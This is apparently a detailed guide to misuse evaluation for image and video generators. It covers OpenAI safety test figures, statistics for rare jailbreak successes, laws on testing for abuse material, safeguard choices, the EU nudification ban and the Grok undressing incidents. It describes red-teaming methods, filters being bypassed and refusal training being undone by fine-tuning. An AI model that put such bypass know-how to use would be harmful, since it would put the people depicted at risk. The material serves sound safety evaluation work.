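Harder prompts produce a higher rate from the same product, so the bottom figures don't show a great improvement followed by a small relapse. In the September test, OpenAI also ran Images 2.0 on the new prompts, and it scored 1.64%, nearly double its April rate. OpenAI may have adjusted the safeguards in between, but the simplest explanation is that the new prompts were harder or the grading stricter.

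On the shared prompts, Images 2.5 had a lower failure rate than its predecessor, 1.09% against 1.64%, though the difference could be chance. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI also reports that it now defines a failure by whether the outcome would do real harm, instead of by matching pictures against a list of forbidden categories. That seems a better test, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. Dropping the measure of wrongful refusals is a loss, since a product can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

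None of these rates covers uses that are absent from the prompts. September's results have rows for eight policy areas, including sexual, political and extremist content, plus a mixed group that includes fabricated pictures of real people. They have no row for removing a watermark or unmasking a face, and the prompts may or may not include such requests. If they don't, Images 2.5 could remove watermarks whenever asked and still score 1.09%. A company could fix much of this without revealing its prompts by publishing how many cover each combination of input, operation and subject.

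### Diagrams of dangerous biology

The same three cards show how OpenAI came to test a use it had named a year earlier. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that without safety controls, GPT‑4o's image generator could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, the generator's launch triggered no tests beyond those already run on GPT‑4o.

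OpenAI did some testing of the product for illegal instructions in general, using 309 automatically written examples and only 25 from the red teamers. On the 25, the product scored 0.999 for safety, which is presumably an average of the grader's scores, since 25 passes and fails can't produce that figure. These tests measured whether the safeguards worked, not whether a picture that got past them would be accurate enough to help anybody.

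In 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by requesting pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert checked the results and, in limited cases, judged them accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then chose safeguards as if the model had a high level of biological capability. It wrote a biological safety policy specifically for images and used 772 pictures to test the monitor that enforces it. OpenAI said the monitor performed comparably to its text filters but gave no figures.

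For Images 2.5, the testers used exams designed for language models. A language model usually answers hard questions better if it can write out its reasoning first, but an image model can write only in the picture. OpenAI therefore prompted the model to draw an image containing both its working and its final answer, and graded only the answer. This was good elicitation, because if the testers had asked for the answer alone, they might well have underestimated what the model could answer.

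Neither Images 2.5 model reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, though OpenAI kept the precautions. This result is compatible with the expert's, because an exam measures what a model knows across many questions, while the expert was looking for individual pictures that somebody could use. A model could fail most of the exam and still draw one diagram good enough to be dangerous. Both findings are hard to weigh because OpenAI published neither the exam scores nor the number of pictures that worried the expert.

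OpenAI's view of hacking changed in the same period. In April, it set cybersecurity aside because it said image models can't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. In September, it tested cybersecurity with the same drawn answers, which are relevant because a person can copy text out of a picture. The models again stayed below the threshold.

The grid would not have helped much here because its six subjects are all people, documents, works or places, which leaves out toxins. Evaluators of any model that can draw labelled diagrams should add dangerous knowledge as a seventh subject.

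### What zero failures can hide

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts at a misuse and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 attempts, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. So a run with no successes is compatible with a rate near 1%, or 10,000 successes in a million comparable requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

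In September's results for extremist content, the rates for Images 2.0 are consistent with one unsafe picture from 39 prompts, and Images 2.5 scored 0.00%. If there were 39 prompts, the improvement is from one failure to none, and by the rule of three, the true rate for Images 2.5 could still be above 7%.

Showing that a misuse works less than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 attempts without a success. If a person spent one minute checking each result, the checking would take 5,000 hours. For severe misuses, a company therefore can't rely on attempts alone and needs another reason to think the misuse is impossible, such as a closed input channel.

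The result also applies only to comparable attempts, so three hundred attempts with one photo and one wording provide almost no evidence about other photos and wordings. The calculation assumes that real users make the same sort of requests as the tester, but a user who adapts after each failure does not.

### Forecasting rare successes

Even when no request in a test produces the harmful output, Jones and colleagues measure how close each one came. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will produce the harmful output when given that request once. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The highest probability usually rises as the number of requests grows, and the method predicts by how much.

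An invented example shows the arithmetic. A tester tries 1,000 different requests, many times each. About one request in 100 works at least once in 10,000 tries, and about one in 1,000 works at least once in 1,000 tries. Written as powers of ten, those chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The method assumes that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Here it went from 4 to 3, so each further step multiplies it by three quarters:

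| Most effective request among | Size of exponent | Chance of working per try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The tester might have sent each of the 1,000 requests once and seen none of them work. Yet the most effective of 100,000 users' requests is forecast to work about one time in fifty. The assumption behind the table comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test instead of using two points.

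Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The method made the dangerous error, forecasting too low, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

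With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 2% could mean 0.2% or 20%, and a company might make different decisions in those two cases. The ten highest values also depend on which requests were in the test. Jones and colleagues mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, an easily measured proxy for whether somebody would get usable help. Their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts.

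The method is unlikely to transfer easily to video. Testers can directly compute the probability that a language model will produce a given sentence, but there is no such number for "a clip in which her friends would recognise her". They would have to generate and grade thousands of clips per request. The grader would also have to be extremely reliable, because one that wrongly flags one harmless clip in 1,000 can't be used to measure a misuse that works once in 10,000. Even so, the method is worth trying on the top few entries on the list, at least for still images.

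### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Sexual images of children come first in the ranking, but a tester can't simply try to produce them, because making one may be a crime whatever the tester's reasons. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce such material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. It says the same about extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

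Testers can avoid much of the problem for adults by using volunteers or synthetic faces, because a picture that the subject has agreed to isn't nonconsensual. Neither option works for children, because they can't give that agreement and UK law covers realistic generated images of children as well as photographs.

The evaluator can still test the parts separately, by checking whether the model draws children well in ordinary scenes and whether it can produce sexual images of consenting or invented adults. If it can do both, it is safest to assume it could combine them, since these models are good at combining things from different pictures. The entry should then read "presumed to work", and nobody needs to make the picture. Weak results on either part offer limited reassurance, because the evaluator may not have drawn out what the model can do.

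Testers can also check some parts of a safeguard with lawful pictures. OpenAI tested its classifier that detects children in uploads on close to 4,000 images of children and adults, some realistic and some not. Because the classifier is cautious, it correctly labelled only 77.6% of the realistic images of adults. To detect known abuse images, OpenAI uses software from Thorn, a child protection organisation, which compares uploads with material already on record. A company can use this software without building its own collection of such images.

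A classifier may do well in these component tests, on ordinary photos and known material, but still miss what this particular model would generate. Checking for that requires generating the material, and the law would have to change to allow it.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise particular people to test AI models for prohibited material, with a legal defence for what they produce during testing. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the proposal covered extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images, as well as advice on grooming children, which a language model could give. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet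 Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The power became law with the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But it only allows ministers to create the defence through further regulations, which Parliament must approve. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any. Until they do, a British company that wants to test its own model this way has no authorisation to rely on.

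Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes the gap more awkward. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the subject's consent. Test results would be natural evidence of those steps, and for images of adults, a company can probably collect them by testing with volunteers.

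The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. Recital 13 explains that the ban should not prevent red teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a "without right" defence. That defence protects people who have legal authority for an act that would otherwise be a crime.

The recital helps, but recitals explain how to read a law and don't create a right to test. This one also leaves the decisive question to each member state, so the same test could be lawful in one country and a serious crime in another. An evaluator needs a lawyer's written opinion for every country where the testers, servers or stored pictures will be.

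## Deciding on release and when to repeat the exercise

Once testing has confirmed a misuse, the company has to decide whether to remove the input channel, restrict the subjects, require proof of consent, filter inputs or outputs, limit who gets access, or accept the risk. European law now determines part of that decision for a few misuses.

### Matching safeguards to uses

The choice depends mostly on whether honest people want the same operation, whether the software can distinguish them from dishonest ones, and how much harm a single undetected misuse would do.

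If no honest person wants the result, as with sexual images of children, the company should block it outright. If honest people do want the operation and their files look different from misusers' files, a filter or a restriction on subjects can work. If the files are identical, like the shopper's photo and the colleague's, a better filter won't help, so the company has to get information from outside the file or close the channel. If a missed misuse does little damage, it may be sensible to leave the use open and monitor it.

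Suppose testing has confirmed all five of the ranked uses on the hypothetical video generator. The choices might be:

| Confirmed use | Do honest people want the operation? | Can the files show who is honest? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a private adult's clothes | Yes, to try on outfits | No | Block nudity, underwear and swimwear on real people, and allow other clothes |
| Producing a voice from a portrait | Rarely | No | Use preset voices unless the user supplies a recording |
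| Copying a voice from a recording | Yes, for dubbing | No | Require a spoken consent statement |
| Altering an identity document | Rarely | Usually, because the document is visible | Refuse the edit |
| Removing a watermark | Sometimes, from their own pictures | No | Refuse when the mark is visible, and accept some misses |

The measure in the second row blocks one conditional distribution, that of voices given a face, but still allows uploads. Users can animate a portrait, but the person in it speaks with an actor's voice. ByteDance's first response to the Seedance voice was less targeted, since it rejected all real faces as references.

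OpenAI's launch ban on editing realistic photos of children depends on a classifier that caught 97% of such photos in testing but correctly recognised only 77.6% of realistic photos of adults. Suppose people upload 100,000 realistic photos, 5,000 of which show children. The classifier catches 4,850 of the photos of children and misses 150. If it classifies the other 22.4% of adults as children, it also blocks 21,280 photos of adults, so about four in five blocked photos show adults. In OpenAI's test, only about one in five blocked photos showed adults, presumably because children made up a far larger share of the test set.

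Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people who upload a child's photo wants to sexualise it. That makes five people. The classifier stops nearly all of them, but it blocks more than 5,000 photos for each person it stops. Most people would accept that many blocked photos to prevent this harm, but hardly anyone would accept them to protect a watermark. A classifier with the same error rates can therefore be good enough for one entry on the list and useless for another.

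Requiring proof of consent takes honest users some time but keeps the feature available. ByteDance later required people to record their own face and voice before making an avatar. Unlike a tick box, this shows that the user is the person in the avatar. But a film-maker who has hired an actor would fail the check, so the company would also need a way for the actor to record a statement. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) points out that consent checks also carry privacy risks, particularly for vulnerable groups such as sex workers. A company that can prove who agreed to a sexual image holds a record that could be stolen and used for blackmail.

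Limiting access, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, mostly gives developers more time. It suits a use for which a safeguard is being developed but doesn't work yet.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable too. OpenAI left fake receipts possible because some people have honest reasons to make them. But a company that accepts a risk should write down how many people it expects to misuse the product, so that someone can notice if the estimate is wrong.

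### When anyone can download the weights

Nearly all of these safeguards run on the company's servers, outside the model itself. People who download the weights get the model without them, or with copies they can delete. The consent statement for voices in the table above would disappear, as would the checks on clothing, documents and watermarks.

The company can still clean the training data, train the model to refuse, or leave out a component such as the one that accepts recordings. It has to do this before release, because it can't recall the weights afterwards, and users can often undo refusal training with some fine-tuning.

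People do use downloadable models this way. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's test of popular image tools on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Seven of the top nine would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, which must refer to a larger group than those nine. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, also found that at least two of the biggest "nudifier" websites send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

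For a company that wants to publish weights, the test with the safeguards off is therefore the deciding evidence. If the top misuses on the list work in that test and only a filter on the server stops them, publishing the weights means accepting all of them. The company could run the model on its own servers for six months and see what people do with it before deciding.

### Whether an output filter makes the list unnecessary

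A company with a very good output filter might wonder why it needs a list of misuses. Any list is incomplete, whereas a filter that recognises harmful pictures can catch them however the user made them. If someone uses an operation that no evaluator thought of to produce a naked picture of a real woman, the filter can still block the picture.

OpenAI took a step in this direction when it switched from matching a taxonomy to judging outcomes in its evaluations of safeguards, but it has not said that it stopped listing uses.

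An output filter is enough when the output is unacceptable whatever it came from, as with child sexual abuse images. But the results of many other misuses look innocent. A landscape image with its watermark removed looks like any other, and a fake steakhouse receipt looks like a real one. A cloned voice reading out bank details might belong to a customer who has lost the ability to speak. The output alone doesn't show who owned the image, whether anyone bought the meal or whether the speaker consented.

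The filter works better if it can also check the input, because it can then detect that an edit removed a watermark or replaced a woman's coat with a bikini. In September 2026, OpenAI described a check that examines uploaded images and prompts together, meant to catch malicious edits. A separate monitor examines the inputs and then the finished picture, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it compares the two. The monitor should compare them, because a model can change something that the prompt never mentioned.

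Even a full comparison of the original and the edited version can't always show whether an edit is a misuse. It can show that a person's clothes were changed, but not whether that person minds. Altered footage of a protest may show a riot that never happened, and a filter would need information about the actual protest to detect this.

The list is still useful here because somebody has to decide what the filter should look for, which test requests to send it, and which uses it can't handle. The monitors are now reasoning models, though, and may well be able to work out why a missing watermark matters without the list. This would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could collect 200 results of confirmed misuses and 200 results of honest uses of the same operations, then ask the monitor to sort them in three rounds. The monitor would see only the outputs in the first round, the outputs with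 their inputs and prompts in the second, and the relevant entries from the list as well in the third. If it did no better in the third round than in the second, the list would be adding little to the filter, but the company would still need it to choose among the other safeguards.

### The European ban on intimate deepfakes

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and added two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.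 National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended for making such material. The second matters more for a general product like the video generator, and has several parts:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
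- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An evaluator's list supplies evidence on each part. An entry shows that somebody foresaw the use, and a probe shows whether it is reproducible. A company should still make the list, even though it could be used as evidence against the company, because the test is what a provider could reasonably foresee. After Grok was used to undress people in photos, no company that accepts photos can plausibly say it never thought of that use.

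The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. A company that releases a model with a good filter could still break the ban later if it ignores reports of people getting round that filter.

Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. A company may therefore develop a model that can draw nudes, as long as the product around it has adequate safeguards. The recital's examples include cleaned training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

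That phrase is weaker than "reliably prevent" in the article itself, and neither sets a numerical threshold. If one attempt in 100 gets past the video generator's filter, it is unclear from the text whether the company has broken the law. The text also doesn't specify how often a use has to work to be reproducible. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

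The ban applies to users only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. It covers use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity, although Alexandersson (2026), in the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, reads the ban as covering private individuals. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is probably a matter for criminal law instead.

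The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could clear up some of these questions, but they probably won't be binding. The Commission describes its earlier guidelines on the Act's other bans as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### How many of Grok's pictures the ban would miss

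The ban on intimate material covers fewer pictures than most people would call sexualised. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity.

This exclusion lets clothing shops offer virtual try-on, which the recital mentions, but it also leaves much of what people did with Grok outside the ban. Seck and Maier objected in March 2026 that the drafts would not necessarily cover pictures of women in bikinis, despite the harm such pictures can do, and the final text did not close this gap.

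No published count of Grok's pictures appears to use the regulation's definition, so we can only infer the size of the gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images included photorealistic images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The @Grok account had mostly refused to generate full nudity, and the requests that reporters recorded in January were for bikinis, so most of the three million images were probably outside the ban. Even if a quarter of them had shown intimate parts, more than two million would not have.

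Some of those pictures are borderline. A thong seen from behind leaves the buttocks exposed, which may be enough. The counts also cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Grok's own app and website, where WIRED later found sexual deepfakes of celebrities, may have produced a larger share of nudes.

The gap probably extends to images of children. The second ban takes its definition from a 2011 directive, which covers sexually explicit conduct and pictures of a child's sexual organs made for primarily sexual purposes. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is the Center's estimate of sexualised pictures of children, and some of them might not meet the directive's definition.

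The regulation allows edits to existing nudes, such as brightening the picture or changing its background, unless they increase the exposure of intimate parts. Removing the blur over somebody's body would therefore presumably break the ban. An evaluator should mark which entries the ban covers, then choose safeguards for the others according to the harm they could cause. For example, a fake bikini picture that reveals no areolae can still distress a woman whose colleagues are passing it around.

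### Duties to assess a feature before launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services create, every year and before they launch a feature with a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it submitted the required report before deploying them.

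Seck and Maier think the answer is clear, since anyone assessing a picture-editing feature in good faith would have foreseen the large number of intimate images. Their inference is slightly hasty, because a company can foresee a problem and misjudge its size, as xAI did in its privacy assessment. But xAI also decided that the @Grok account needed no separate assessment, and that decision will be hard to defend if the Commission finds that the account was a critical change.

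The UK has a similar rule. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. Among other things, Ofcom is looking at whether X updated its assessment of illegal content before making a significant change to its service.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, gives an idea of how detailed such an assessment has to be, although it concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission provisionally found that Meta did not sufficiently assess specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated clips in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the general risk, which then stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings. If the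 Commission confirms them, a platform will risk being found in breach if its risk assessment only mentions "manipulated images", or if it lists the misuses in detail but does nothing about them.

These duties fall on platforms. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks them to identify risks that could affect society on a large scale. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide which are serious enough to manage. Seck and Maier complain that intimate images and child abuse material are in this second group, so each provider decides whether to manage them.

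The new bans have reduced that discretion for those two harms, at least when a model becomes part of a product. The company still decides how to handle watermark removal, voices generated from portraits, and addresses worked out from photos, unless another law applies.

### Too little regulation, or too much

Critics who want more regulation can point out that little changed when the ban took effect. Mantzarlis checked the ten most visited nudifier websites that morning, and nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on tick boxes and pop-up warnings about consent. When the reporters uploaded a photorealistic picture of an invented person to ten sites, none rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free.

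It is early to judge the law after one morning. The test also can't show that the sites broke it, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture didn't exist. The reporters used an invented face to avoid wronging a real person. They suggest that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploads or set up a legally protected way to test the sites with donated photos.

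*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argued in October that EU rules act only after the harm is done, depend on victims to find and report the pictures, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That phrase is broad, and they found live manipulated images of only eight members. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier beside the politician's biography or portrait. They want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

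Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should first enforce the ones it has. For Grok, enforcement seems more urgent, because the duty to assess a feature before launch was already in force when X added its edit button.

Concern about overregulation centres on open models. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on automated decisions, has warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports the group's argument that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. She thinks the new rules take account of this, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result.

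Alexandersson is less sure. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned practices, and he finds it unclear whether publishing weights alone counts as offering a banned system. The regulation requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. But another factor is whether misuse requires "significant technical modification", and people could dispute whether a few hours of fine-tuning is significant.

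Small websites can ignore European law until somebody blocks them or cuts off their payments, so the critics who want more regulation have the better evidence there. Those who fear too much regulation have a fair point that a small developer can't easily tell whether publishing a model risks a €35 million fine. Neither argument excuses a company that runs its own model on its own servers, because it can see what people do with the product, change the filter the same day, and afford a lawyer.

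### When to repeat the exercise

A list goes out of date when the product changes, and sometimes when it doesn't. Starting again each time would take weeks, so it makes sense to decide in advance which changes matter and which part of the work each one calls for:

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new input channel | The @Grok account starts accepting photos to edit | Every cell for that type of input |
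| Better fidelity | Grok Imagine keeps faces recognisable | Every probe that failed or gave a poor result |
| Easier access | X puts an edit button on other people's pictures | The scores for ease and scale, and the safeguard tests |
| A new distribution route | A chatbot posts its results in public threads | The scores for scale and for how hard the harm is to undo |
| A reported misuse | Reporters describe people undressing women with Grok | That use and its neighbours in the grid |

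A new type of input adds at most 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 cells to the grid, which take about five hours at two minutes each. Each cell in the full grid has 17 neighbours, which are cells that differ from it in only one respect: three with another input, seven with another operation, five with another subject and two with another authorisation. If users are undressing adults in photos, the neighbours include the same edit to video clips of adults and to photos of children.

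Better fidelity is the easiest trigger for repeating the exercise to overlook, because it can arrive without any new feature in the interface. The next version of the hypothetical generator may render the talking colleague's face accurately even though nobody decided to allow it.

OpenAI's September release of ChatGPT Images 2.5 included several triggers at once. The one new safety challenge OpenAI named was greater realism, which could make deepfakes more convincing. The release also added generation from sketches, which is a new kind of input, and prompts that users can share, which could spread harmful techniques. OpenAI may have tested both for misuse, but its system card doesn't report separate results for them.

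The triggers should leave little room for argument. xAI argued that the @Grok account only gave access to existing services, and a product manager could use the same argument to excuse nearly any new button from review. A simple rule is that any change to the inventory of input channels and access routes triggers a review, even if the model and data stay the same.

Reports of misuse of rivals' products should also be a reason to repeat the exercise, because a misuse that works on one company's image editor will probably work on another's. The company should also set a date, perhaps every six months, for going through the top of the list even if nothing has happened.

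### A one-page release record

The release file needs a short record for each high-ranking use, so that decision-makers can see the evidence and later teams can see the reasons for the decision. Someone has to be responsible for each record. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that signatories of the code must assign: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which means checking that the others are doing their jobs. A small company may not have four people for these roles, but the person who owns a risk should not also provide assurance.

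This record covers clothing changes on the hypothetical video generator, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Video generator, version 1.0, through the app and the developer interface; weights not released |
| Use | Photo, replace clothing, identifiable adult, no consent |
| Likely harm | A sexualised or humiliating clip that viewers take for real |
| Ranking score | 12 out of 12 |
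| Model without safeguards | 44 of 50 attempts convincing on a phone screen, with six volunteers |
| First product test | App: 0 of 300 attempts worked. Developer interface: 214 of 300 |
| Decision | Run the same filter on both routes, comparing the upload, the prompt and the result; block nudity, underwear and swimwear on real people |
| Second product test | App: 0 of 300. Developer interface: 2 of 300 |
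| Honest requests blocked | 31 of 300 requests for coats, suits and sports kit |
| Options rejected | Closing photo uploads, because most advertised uses need them; a consent tick box, because anyone can tick it |
| Remaining risk | Success rate of up to about 1% in the app and 2% through the developer interface; humiliating edits with ordinary clothes still work |
| EU ban | Covers nude results; leaves out most swimwear, which the company blocks anyway |
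| Responsible | Owner: head of video. Oversight: board risk committee. Monitoring: trust and safety team. Assurance: internal audit |
| After release | Weekly count of reports and blocked requests; suspend accounts that keep trying; answer victims within a day |
| Repeat when | The model improves, an input or access route changes, someone proposes releasing the weights, or a report comes in; otherwise in six months |
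| Signed | Name, date and any disagreement between the scorers |

The record leaves out the wording that got past the filter, because release files circulate widely and sometimes leak. The testers need that wording to repeat the probe, so it belongs in a separate file that few people can open.

Percentages can make the remaining risk look smaller than it is, so the company should also estimate how many people would be harmed. If users of the developer interface make 1,000 such requests a day, a success rate of 2 in 300 means about seven fake clips a day, and the upper limit of 2% means about twenty. A manager who finds seven victims a day unacceptable should launch the app but keep the developer interface closed until the filter is better.
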